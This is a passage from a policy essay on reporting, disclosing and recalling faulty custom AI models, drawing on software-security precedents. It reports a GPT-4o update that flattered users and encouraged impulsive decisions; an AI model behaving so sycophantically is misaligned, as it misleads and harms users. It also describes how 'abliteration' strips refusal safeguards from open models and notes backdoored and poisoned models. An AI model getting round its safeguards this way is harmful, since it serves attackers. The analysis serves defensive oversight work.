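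Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in both states. California's SB 53, in the copy published by the law firm Sidley, exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so people may not be able to read what others have reported. The state can share reports with other parts of government, but a housing charity couldn't search them for similar cases.

Public databases are easier to search. They include the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Agarwal and Nene, cited by Rao and colleagues, point out that each uses its own criteria, so one may include an event that another leaves out. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A national newspaper might report the poisoning, but it probably wouldn't report that a tenant wrongly paid for a new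 tap.

The OECD has also published a common reporting framework. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems aims to align with it, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Common categories of harm would make reports easier to compare. Investigators would also need each report to include the hashes of the base model, adapter and chat template, the version date and the host to trace a shared fault.

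Suppose a database contains 40 reports of false advice about repairs, and 12 of them involve the same base model. If 5 per cent of all custom models use that base, about two of the 40 reports should involve it by chance. The probability of 12 or more is about 1 in 3 million, so the base is worth testing. But if only 12 of the 40 reports included the base model, and four of those listed this one, the probability would be about 1 in 450. An analyst who checked hundreds of bases would expect to find a coincidence like that.

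This calculation requires knowing how common the base model is. Registered hosts could help establish that by reporting totals. The calculation also assumes that the base is as common among letting agencies as elsewhere. If one supplier had sold most of the agencies chatbots built on this model, the model would appear often in their complaints even if it had no fault.

Incident reports are filed after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws, which are conditions that could lead to harm. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue people who investigated in good faith. A shared coordination system would pass each report to everyone whose models might have the same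 flaw. Rao and colleagues cite the paper when they discuss the lack of a central body to receive such reports and the lack of infrastructure for acting on serious flaws.

Coordination matters even more for custom models, because the person who finds a flaw usually can't know which other models share it. If the housing charity found that a base model gave false answers about repairs, it could send the coordinator one report with the model's hash and the questions it asked. The coordinator would give the flaw a number, as already happens with software vulnerabilities, and alert the developer and every registered host. Each host could then test its customers' models with the same questions.

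People running downloaded copies would have to find out from a public notice. For a false answer about repairs, the coordinator could publish the full report at once, since nobody gains much from knowing how to trigger it. But a prompt that proves a jailbreak works also lets attackers use it, so the coordinator could give hosts time to protect their customers before publishing. No delay would be long enough for everyone running a downloaded copy to act.

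## What malware and software supply-chain response teach

Computer security teams have spent decades warning people whose machines they can't see or control. They have also dealt with millions of distinct files and with faulty components hidden inside other products. Many of their methods would work for custom models, but some depend on properties that models don't have.

### Malware that varies itself

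Early antivirus programs relied on signatures. An analyst studied a malicious file, picked out a hash or byte sequence that identified it, and sent that signature to every customer. This worked while attackers sent everyone the same file. Malware authors responded with polymorphic malware, which re-encrypts or rearranges its own code as it spreads, so each victim gets a file that does the same damage but has a different hash. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports that the antivirus company Symantec released nearly 1.8 million signatures in 2008 and still missed much of the malware made for one victim or a few.

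Antivirus companies also began to watch what programs do. A program that starts encrypting every document on a computer is probably ransomware, whatever its hash. The companies began to judge files by reputation too, based partly on how many computers have a file and which ones.

Polonium, Symantec's reputation system, links each file to the machines that have it. It used reports from 48 million volunteers' machines, which listed 903 million different files between 2007 and early 2010. Each machine starts with a reputation score based on how its owner uses it, and each unknown file starts with a probability of being good, which is higher if many machines have the file. The algorithm then raises the scores of files found on reputable machines, uses the files' scores to update the machines' reputations, and repeats both steps.

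A single machine barely changes the odds that a file is good. In a simplified version of the calculation, a machine that is certainly good multiplies those odds by 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004. Four such machines raise the odds by 1.6 per cent, while 1,000 multiply them by about 55.

At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, Polonium detected 87 per cent of the malware among files that at least four machines had reported. For files on two or three machines it detected only 48 per cent, which Chau and colleagues call too low to use. About 850 million of the files, or 94 per cent, appeared on only one machine. Some were probably malware altered for a single victim, but others were legitimate programs that Windows had modified during installation. The researchers suggest listing a new file's reputation as "unknown" when it has appeared on fewer than about five machines.

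A personal model would stay rare for as long as it existed. Rarity is evidence that a file is malicious only if malicious files are rare more often than good ones. If 90 per cent of the malicious files that people encounter are rare, and 30 per cent of the good ones are, learning that a file is rare triples the odds that it is malicious. But if every personal model is unique, learning that one is unique doesn't change the odds, and a filter that blocked rare files would block every personal model.

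Reputation is more useful for a model's parts than for the whole model. An adapter may exist on only one laptop, but its base model, chat template and runtime are probably on thousands. A runtime could warn the user when a template differs from the one nearly everyone else uses with that base. Such a warning might have exposed the poisoned templates in the Malspark scan. An investigator could also look at what else came from the same source. *Guilt by Association*, by Tamersoy, Roundy and Chau, judges a program by the other files found alongside it, and a hub could similarly judge a new model partly by the uploader's other models.

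Monitoring behaviour works well for AI agents, because an agent that downloads and runs a script nobody asked for looks much like malware doing the same. Such monitoring would still miss a polite but false answer about repairs, as would a host's harm classifiers.

### Log4Shell and buried components

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. A feature added in 2013 let log messages contain references that Log4j would look up, including on other computers. An attacker could, for example, type such a reference into a website's search box. If the website logged the search, Log4j could fetch the attacker's code and run it. This flaw, known as Log4Shell, became public on 9 December 2021. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j's volunteer maintainers, released a fix the next day.

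Finding every program that contained Log4j was harder. Google (2021) searched Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, and at first counted 35,863 affected packages, more than 8 per cent of the total. Three days later it cut the count by about half, to just over 17,000, or about 4 per cent, because only one of the two Log4j components in the original warning had the flaw.

In the first count, only about 7,000 of the affected packages used Log4j directly. The rest depended on it through other packages, in most cases five levels down and in some nine. Java developers usually specify an exact version of each package they use, so a fix often has to move up one level at a time. If each of five maintainers takes two weeks to notice the fix one level down and release an update, the last one finishes after ten weeks. Developers who use npm, the JavaScript package collection, often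 accept a range of versions instead and get a fix the next time they build their software.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, studied the response to the Log4j flaw. Its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) found that there was no "customer list" for Log4j, so organisations had to search their own systems. Those that responded best already knew where they used it. One government department spent 33,000 hours on the response. Some of the groups the board interviewed kept software bills of materials, but none had used them to find Log4j, so similar lists for models may also go unused in an incident. Researchers kept finding related flaws, so Apache released four fixes in 18 days, and some organisations had to update repeatedly.

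The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4Shell, though it noted that nobody collected reliable figures on attacks. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, which seems likely. According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and about 13 per cent of those downloads still had the flaw. Sonatype sells security tools, but it runs Maven Central, so it can count the downloads directly.

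A similar count now exists for models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, mostly for backdoors or files that could run malicious code. They found that public code in 5,040 GitHub projects named 3,757 of these models. One flagged sentiment classifier appeared in 449 projects and 82 web applications, and 24 other models had been fine-tuned from it. The total overstates the danger somewhat, because Hugging Face publishes the most frequently named model for software testing.

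The flagged models had 419 declared children, and the scanner had also flagged 43 of them. The other 376 may still be unsafe. Most of the sentiment model's children, for example, had never been scanned. The count also covers only public code and declared parents, and the flags don't cover faults such as false advice.

The search for affected models resembles the search for Log4j in that nobody has a list of users, and the faulty component may be several steps removed from the final product. But a Java program that depends on Log4j through five levels of dependencies usually still contains a copy of Log4j's code, which investigators can find by opening enough nested files. A model five generations removed from a faulty base contains no separate copy of the base, so investigators have to rely on records or lineage tests.

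Fixes also spread less easily among models. A developer who updates Log4j changes a version number, rebuilds the program and tests it. An adapter fits the base model it was trained on, so adding it to a corrected base produces a combination that nobody has tested. If the combination works badly, the customer has to retrain the adapter, which may be impossible if the contractor kept the training data. A host could automatically move every adapter to the newest base, as npm does with packages, but that would risk breaking many of them.

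### Numbers, scores and statements

Thousands of organisations that had never worked together could coordinate on the Log4Shell flaw partly because it had a shared identifier, CVE-2021-44228. The number comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known software flaw one identifier. Without a shared identifier, two companies might not realise that their warnings were about the same flaw.

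A second system, CVSS, gives flaws a severity score from 0 to 10. Log4Shell scored 10 because an attack was easy, needed no special access, and didn't require the victim to do anything. The Cyber Safety Review Board points out that this score doesn't reflect what a particular organisation uses the software for or how exposed it is.

A third system, VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), lets a supplier or anyone else state whether a product is affected by a particular flaw. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, allows four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. Often a component has the flaw but the product containing it is safe, perhaps because the product never runs the faulty code. A "not affected" statement saves customers from urgently replacing a product that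 works. The lack of a statement from a supplier doesn't indicate whether its product is safe.

Most faults in models don't qualify for a CVE number. OpenAI (2025) doesn't assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks or hallucinations, and generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVEs are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses". It treats a model's tendency to give certain answers as a statistical property that the surrounding application should control. It makes a possible exception for a backdoor deliberately trained into a particular set of weights.

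This is a reasonable way to keep the CVE list useful, but it leaves the false repair advice without a number. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a separate list, Common Flaws and Exposures, for unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. Many custom models have no stated purpose, though, so it would be hard to decide what counts as a flaw in them. *Building Trust* (2024) suggests that a neutral committee assign the numbers and notes that a claimed flaw in a model must meet statistical standards.

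Existing reporting forms would make this difficult. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most ask for the model's name but have no standard fields for its version or how the user accessed it. Their own system can send one machine-readable report to many developers and databases. They leave for future work any flaws that spread through fine-tuning.

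A list of flaws must also specify which models have each one. Software lists usually give a range of versions. The Log4Shell warning could cover releases from 2013 up to the fix, because each release either contained the faulty code or didn't. The equivalent for a base model would be "this model and all its descendants", but later training may have removed the flaw from some descendants, and the others may show it at very different rates.

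One solution is to define a fault by a set of test questions, a rule for marking the answers, and a maximum acceptable failure rate. Suppose the housing charity sets the maximum at 1 per cent and collects 500 independent answers from each model. A model that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time would average five failures, with a 4 per cent chance of at most one and a 3 per cent chance of ten or more. The charity could then assign the VEX statuses as follows.

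| Failures in 500 answers | Status |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Not affected, or fixed if an earlier version had the fault |
| 2 to 9 | Under investigation |
| 10 or more | Affected |

The middle category is large. A model that fails on 2 per cent of answers, twice the limit, would have only a 54 per cent chance of reaching ten failures. More answers would settle more cases, but even 500 from each of a million models would be 500 million answers. For most models, the charity would have to start from rough equivalents of the reasons that CISA accepts for a "not affected" status.

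| Reason in software | Equivalent for a custom model |
|---|---|
| The component isn't present | The model doesn't descend from the faulty base |
| The faulty code isn't present | Later training removed the behaviour |
| The faulty code never runs | The operator uses the model only for an unrelated task |
| An attacker can't control the faulty code | Only trusted people can write the prompts |
| Existing protections prevent an attack | A filter blocks the bad answers |

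Good records or a lineage test could establish the first reason without querying the model. Establishing the second always requires testing the model. The fourth is useful for jailbreaks but not for false advice, which can occur without an attacker. CISA accepts the last reason only if the protections completely prevent known attacks, so a filter that caught 99 per cent of the false answers wouldn't qualify.

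Any status would apply only to the complete system the charity tested, and a model that trains every night would need a status with an expiry date.

Severity scores would also have to change, because CVSS measures what an attacker could do and barely accounts for how often ordinary users would be harmed. A fault that looks minor in one model with 12 users can cause thousands of bad answers a day if a million such models share it. The score should therefore depend on how many models have the fault, how often it causes a bad answer, and how much harm each bad answer does.

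It would also make sense to give each shared fault one number instead of a separate number for every model, because the existing system for software vulnerabilities is already struggling with volume. SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and that NIST no longer tries to analyse all of them fully.

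### Emergency channels that are too weak or too strong

A warning helps only if someone acts on it, and software companies have tried to make computers respond to warnings automatically. Web certificates are an early example. A certificate links a website's name to its public key, so a browser can check that it has reached the real site. If someone steals the matching private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. Browsers find out by downloading a list of revoked certificates or by asking the issuer about a particular one.

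Revocation was common. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) used 74 scans of the internet and found that 8 per cent of the certificates websites were using had been revoked. But checking for revocation took time and data, and browsers on phones didn't do it. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* reported that after Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that could leak websites' private keys, Internet Explorer and Opera were the only major browsers that handled a wide variety of revocations correctly.

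Even when a browser did check, it usually loaded the page if it got no reply. An attacker who could intercept someone's connection to a website could often block the check too, so the protection tended to fail when the user most needed it. Browser makers chose this approach because otherwise a fault at one certificate company could have made all its customers' websites unreachable.

The opposite failure occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike had designed the update channel to deliver information about new threats within minutes, and it sent the file to customers without trying it on a small group first. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it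 had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Many machines crashed on every restart before they could download the correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand.

A runtime that checked a list of faulty models before loading one would face the same choice as a browser. If it loaded the model when it couldn't complete the check, anyone could avoid the check by disconnecting from the internet. If it refused, people who chose a downloaded model because it works offline couldn't use it that way. Blocking every listed model also carries a risk, because one mistaken entry for a popular base model could disable thousands of sound models. The best choice depends on what the model does. A runtime could reasonably refuse to start an agent that makes payments, but only show a warning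 for one that helps write novels.

For hosted models, the greater danger is that the host can push a faulty correction to every model at once. Suppose a correction to a base model damages one in 50 of the million custom models built on it. Applying it to all of them would damage 20,000. Trying it first on a random 1 per cent would damage about 200, which should be enough for the host to notice the problem and stop.

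However, the variety among custom models makes such trials less reliable than they are for identical copies of a program. If the correction damages only one model in 10,000, a trial of 10,000 models has a 37 per cent chance of including none of the damaged ones. The damage is also harder to notice than a computer that won't start, because a model that has become worse at reading leases still responds to users. To detect it, the host would have to run each customer's own tests before and after the correction, and many customers have none. Reversing the correction is easier, though, because the host can restore the old version from its own servers without visiting any machines.

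### Patching code and changing weights

Organisations that couldn't install the Log4j update could instead delete JndiLookup.class, the file that contained the faulty code. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that many security engineers used temporary measures such as this one. Deleting the file worked because programmers had written Log4j in separate parts with known purposes. An engineer could read the faulty code, see why it was dangerous, and remove it without rewriting the rest.

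Some faults in custom models are just as easy to separate. An operator can replace a bad chat template, delete a false note from stored memory, or remove an adapter that is still in its own file. But if the letting agency's base model learned the false rule about repairs in its original training, there is no file to delete. The rule probably depends on many weights that also help the model answer other questions about leases, and perhaps nobody knows which ones.

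The base developer can train the model on correct answers, but this may also change answers that were already right. The model might still apply the false rule, either less often or only for certain wordings, as happened with some attempts to remove misalignment. Engineers who remove a faulty piece of code can check that it is gone, but after retraining, the developer can only ask the 500 questions again and see whether the model fails less often. Someone then has to repeat the test on each custom model built from the corrected version.

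## Containing and recalling a faulty model

Retraining the letting agency's base model and testing everything built on it could take weeks, while tenants would keep getting false advice about repairs. Someone has to stop the harm first and then find the other copies, and people often confuse the actions these two jobs need.

| Action | What it does | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stops further harm, for example by blocking answers about repairs | The model still has the fault |
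| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back into service | The earlier version may have the fault too |
| Takedown | Removes the model from a hub | Existing copies still work |
| Revocation | Cancels a key, signature or licence | Software that doesn't check will run the model anyway |
| Repair | Changes the model so that it no longer has the fault | Other copies keep the fault |
| Recall | Finds running copies and descendants, then stops, repairs or replaces them | Copies that nobody can find |

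### Corrections designed for a few large models

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe what the developer of a frontier model can do if the model proves dangerous after release. They wrote for developers that control access to their models, and they consider most of these measures unenforceable for open models. A host has that control over its customers' models, but some of the measures work better than others on a million small models.

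| Correction | Hosted custom model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Block certain users | Works against misuse, but not against a fault that affects everyone | Not possible |
| Limit how often people can use it | Does little if the model has only 12 users | Not possible |
| Restrict features, for example by filtering answers | Works, and one filter can cover a whole family | Only if the operator installs the filter |
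| Restrict uses | The host may not know what each model is for | Possible in the licence, but hard to enforce |
| Shut it down | Works for one adapter or a whole base | Only if it runs on rented servers |

Automatic triggers also need adjusting. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the developer's system cuts off most customers when users mark more than 3 per cent of responses as unsatisfactory. If a custom model has seven conversations a day, a single bad rating is 14 per cent, enough to trigger the cutoff. The host would have to set a minimum number of complaints, or apply the percentage to a whole family of models.

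O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and their safety-critical customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model or a human operator. A host can't negotiate with a million customers, but when training starts it could ask each one what should happen if the model has to stop and whether anyone could get hurt if it does.

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 was a much simpler case, with one model and one operator. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,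 a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, and free users got the old version back before paying ones (Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*).

A company hosting custom models would have found each of these steps harder. So many people used the same version of GPT-4o that OpenAI needed only a weekend to see the pattern. OpenAI could also reach all of them by editing one system prompt. A hosting company's customers write their own system prompts, and an extra instruction from the company might conflict with theirs. OpenAI also had a previous version that it trusted, while a customer whose first adapter is faulty can only go back to the base model.

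OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A host could make the same mistake after a repair if it relied on general quality scores or customer ratings, so it has to test for the particular fault.

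### Recalling hosted models

Suppose the housing charity tells the host about the false advice. The host saves a copy of the letting agency's adapter and the logs, then disables the adapter. Switching the chatbot to the base model would be risky, because the fault may have come from there. Referring tenants to the agency's staff would be safer for now.

Next, the host searches its records for siblings and finds 1,250 adapters on the same base. Blocking them all would be excessive, since many never discuss leases. Let q be the probability that a sibling has the fault, H the harm it would then do each day, and C the cost of a day without it. The host should block the sibling if

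q × H > C

For example, another letting agency's chatbot might have a 50 per cent chance of having the fault. If the fault would cause £200 of harm a day and blocking the chatbot would cost £60 a day, the host should block it, because the expected harm is £100 a day. A sibling model that writes product descriptions may be just as likely to have the fault, but it would do almost no harm. The host can act on much weaker evidence if it uses a narrower measure. If a filter that blocks only answers about repairs costs the agency £5 a day, it is worth using whenever the chance of a fault is above 2.5 per cent.

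The base developer then has to correct the base model, and the host has to retest every adapter on the new version. Asking all 1,250 models the charity's 500 questions would produce 625,000 answers, which at a second each would take one machine a week, or 100 machines less than two hours. The host also needs to check that each adapter still performs its own task, because some will need retraining to fit the corrected base.

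Finally, the host can search its logs for other tenants who received the false answer, but it will probably need the letting agencies to contact them. Tenants who have already paid for repairs will still need refunds after the model is replaced.

How easily the host can undo a change depends on how the customer made it. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that engineers can reverse a change on its own if it was made to an isolated part of a model, but need a complete saved copy of the model to reverse changes embedded in its layers. Engineers can't attribute a merged model's behaviour to any one parent. If one parent is faulty, the safest option is to repeat the merge without it.

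Even when engineers know exactly how one round of training changed the weights, they may not be able to subtract it cleanly. Suppose a company trains a model on confidential records, then trains it to refuse certain requests, and later has to remove the records. Let θ₀ be the original weights, θ₁ the weights after the records, and θ₂ the weights after both rounds. Subtracting the first change gives

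θ₂ − (θ₁ − θ₀) = θ₀ + (θ₂ − θ₁)

Simple subtraction leaves the original model plus the safety training of a model that already knew the records. The company wants a model that had the same safety training without ever seeing the records, and that training might have changed the weights differently. In experiments on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) reports that simple subtraction was worse at hiding the secrets while preserving refusals than a method that accounted for the later safety training.

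If a personal model trains every night and learned something false three weeks before its owner noticed, rolling it back to before the error would lose three weeks of learning. Repeating the training without the bad example would keep the rest of that learning, but only if the owner's device had saved each night's data.

### Recalling downloaded models

When a faulty model has already been downloaded, the first step is usually to remove it from the hubs that host it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, because it makes copies harder to find. But people who already have copies can upload them again, as someone did with the poisoned model on Ollama.

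Models deleted from one site can reappear on another in large numbers. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses, after pressure from payment companies. Civitai had announced the change in advance, and users organised to save the models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". The organisers built a separate website where people could find the models by entering the original name or SHA-256 hash. A hub could use the same hashes to block exact copies, but a model saved in another format would get past the block.

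A hub should also leave a notice at the model's old address that explains the fault and links to a corrected version. Otherwise, a user who finds only an error message may look for another copy. If people had to log in to download the model, the hub can email them too, but it can't contact anyone who got the file elsewhere.

Warnings may not reach the users of later versions either. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and documented licence terms disappearing or changing between steps. A recall notice will probably be passed on less reliably than a licence, because the licence is available when people copy the model and the notice may arrive years later.

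Runtimes could refuse to load any file whose hash is on a list of faulty models. This would stop exact copies, but not versions that someone had compressed or trained further, unless the list included their hashes. It would also fail if the runtime skipped the check whenever it couldn't reach the list, as browsers did when checking for revoked certificates.

Cloud companies can reach some of the remaining copies. O'Brien and colleagues point out that these companies run most large AI deployments, including those of open models, and could help shut down dangerous ones. They would first have to find out which customers had the faulty model. Nobody can remotely remove a copy from a laptop that stays offline, so its owner would have to hear about the fault and delete it.

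### How many copies keep running

Suppose a faulty base model has 10,000 descendants (the figures here are invented). Hosts run 60 per cent of them and stop all of those. Another 25 per cent are in apps that download updates, and a corrected version reaches four out of five of these. Nobody is tracking the other 15 per cent.

| Descendants | Total | Stopped or replaced | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
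| Hosted | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| With an update channel | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Untracked | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The recall reaches 80 per cent of the models, but the people running it would calculate a success rate of 94 per cent because they know about only 8,500 models.

Complaints wouldn't reveal the difference. If the remaining 2,000 models had the same use, fault rate and reporting rate as the 12-user models in earlier examples, together they would give 24 bad answers a day and draw about one complaint.

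Delivering the update to every app would fix another 500 models, but most of the remaining copies are untracked. The number of models can also be misleading, because a single untracked model could have more users than all the hosted ones combined.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Some models are dangerous because they work as their makers intended. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean someone has removed their safeguards (Stokel-Walker, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). Abliteration builds on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part makes the model much more likely to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

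Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without safeguards doesn't necessarily fit that description. In early October it removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Another version from the same uploader stayed online, even though the uploader claimed it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Models from other developers that were openly intended for cyberattacks also stayed online. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one and not the others. If the name was the reason, the uploader could publish the same weights again under a less explicit name.

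Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, a tool for removing safeguards, calls them "censorship" and says that his tool merely "turns a model into an answering machine". He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Models without safeguards do have legitimate uses in security work. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert who worries about their free distribution, agrees that they help professionals investigate weaknesses. Hugging Face had to use a downloaded model to investigate the July break-in because commercial models would not process the evidence.

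Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, especially since publishers lose control of a model once they release it. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed.

Taking these models off a hub wouldn't stop a determined criminal. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese open model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. Removing the models would still stop some people who lack the money or skill to do this. Weidmann's defence is therefore a better argument for letting researchers use such models than for letting anyone download them anonymously. A hub could require researchers to identify themselves,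 although it couldn't prevent them from passing the files on.

### Models trained on LAION-5B

Removing faulty training data can also be much easier than recalling the models that learned from it. LAION-5B, a dataset published by the non-profit LAION, lists more than five billion captioned links to web images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse among the linked images, and LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed (LAION, 2024). According to The Decoder, anyone who still had the old dataset could compare the two lists and delete the same links.

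Comparing lists cannot remove the influence of child sexual abuse images from a model already trained on them. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, which all have millions of users, have disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). The Stanford researchers recommended retiring image generators trained on the dataset (PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM*, 2024). When the cleaned version came out, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

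One of these models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, remained on Hugging Face for eight months after LAION withdrew the dataset. It had more than 6 million downloads in its last month there, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The AI company Runway removed it in August 2024, but described this as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained (ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*). A user who read only that statement wouldn't have known there was a reason to delete the model.

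Civitai kept the model and hundreds of its derivatives, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Copies also reappeared on Hugging Face. One was still there in August 2026, and its *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes it as a mirror of the deprecated original.

The dataset may have affected medical models too. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues, 2024) investigates PLIP, a model that interprets pathology images and was trained partly on 32,000 images from LAION-5B. Wang and colleagues don't know whether any of those images were illegal. They found four published healthcare models that used PLIP, but the search took more than 60 hours because they had to read papers and model cards by hand. Reviewing each downstream model took at least two hours. At that rate, checking 10,000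 downstream models would take one person more than ten years. Wang and colleagues propose machine-readable records so that the owners of downstream models could be warned automatically.

### Chinese models in American products

In November 2026 the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned American companies about their growing use of Chinese open models. They said that removing these models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

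This warning compares AI models to Chinese telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. In their foreword, the chairs say that replacing the descendants of an AI model "can take months of work" and that tracing them is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. Both estimates could be right, because a company that knows which models it uses might replace one in months, while removing them from the whole economy could take years because many companies don't know which models are in the products they buy.

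Airbnb, one of the companies the committees investigated, knows which models it runs. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, including for an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. To replace Qwen, Airbnb would have to customise another base model and repeat its tests. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so Alibaba might not warn it directly about a fault.

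The chairs are mainly concerned with who developed these models. A safety recall would normally require evidence of a particular fault, and recalling every model from one country would stop many that work properly. The chairs' recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating a bill of materials for AI. These measures would be much easier than a general recall because they apply to fewer operators and would help companies find the models first.

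### Who may order a recall

O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who can restrict a model, but they don't say how to divide that authority. One of their examples is Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. In one of their scenarios, a security team's leader shuts down a dangerous model before dawn without waking the chief executive.

The company running a vaccine trial or an independent safety board can pause it if a participant falls ill. The board then investigates, and regulators review its recommendation before the trial restarts. This makes it easier to pause than to resume, which is sensible if a pause is short and a mistake could kill people.

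Custom models could have a similar system, with limits on what each party can stop. The letting agency could switch off its own chatbot at any time. The host could block any adapter for a few days if it had good evidence of a fault, and the base developer could ask hosts to block a faulty version of its model. An independent reviewer should have to approve keeping someone else's model offline for longer, since the host and the developer both have a financial interest in the result.

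Governments may also have to intervene when a company refuses to act. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The provider can comply fully only if it still controls the copies. For a downloaded model, it can do little more than stop distributing the weights and publish a warning.

A mistaken recall can do serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting a model down can break the products built on it, and that in some industries people could die as a result. Even a low error rate can affect many people. If a host used a lineage test to find relatives of a faulty model and blocked every match, a false-match rate of 1 per cent would block 10,000 out of a million unrelated models. If each blocked model had 12 users, that would affect 120,000 people.

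Owners of blocked models need a quick way to appeal. The blocking notice should identify the exact version, describe the evidence and include the test questions, unless publishing them would help attackers. The host could then rerun the test and restore the model if it passed, and an independent reviewer could decide disputed cases. Human reviewers couldn't check 10,000 models quickly, so unless the harm is severe, it would be better to run the automatic test before blocking any model.

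Giving owners notice can also give them time to copy a model before it is removed. Civitai's announcement gave people time to save the models it was about to delete. If a host lets customers download their weights, a criminal who gets a week's warning can do the same. A host that finds good evidence of deliberate misuse should therefore block the model first and hear the appeal afterwards. An honest customer whose model has a minor fault should normally get a warning first.

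### A switch that reaches everyone's model

In principle, runtimes could include a switch to disable any model anywhere, including the 2,000 copies that the recall in the example missed. But the switch would be very dangerous. An error could disable working models around the world at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed Windows computers, and a hacker who stole the key could do the same deliberately.

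Splitting control among several organisations would reduce the risk of theft. Suppose there are five keys and any three are enough to disable a model. If each key has an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that thieves get at least three is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. But the thefts might not be independent if the organisations used the same security software, and a government could compel any three that were in its territory.

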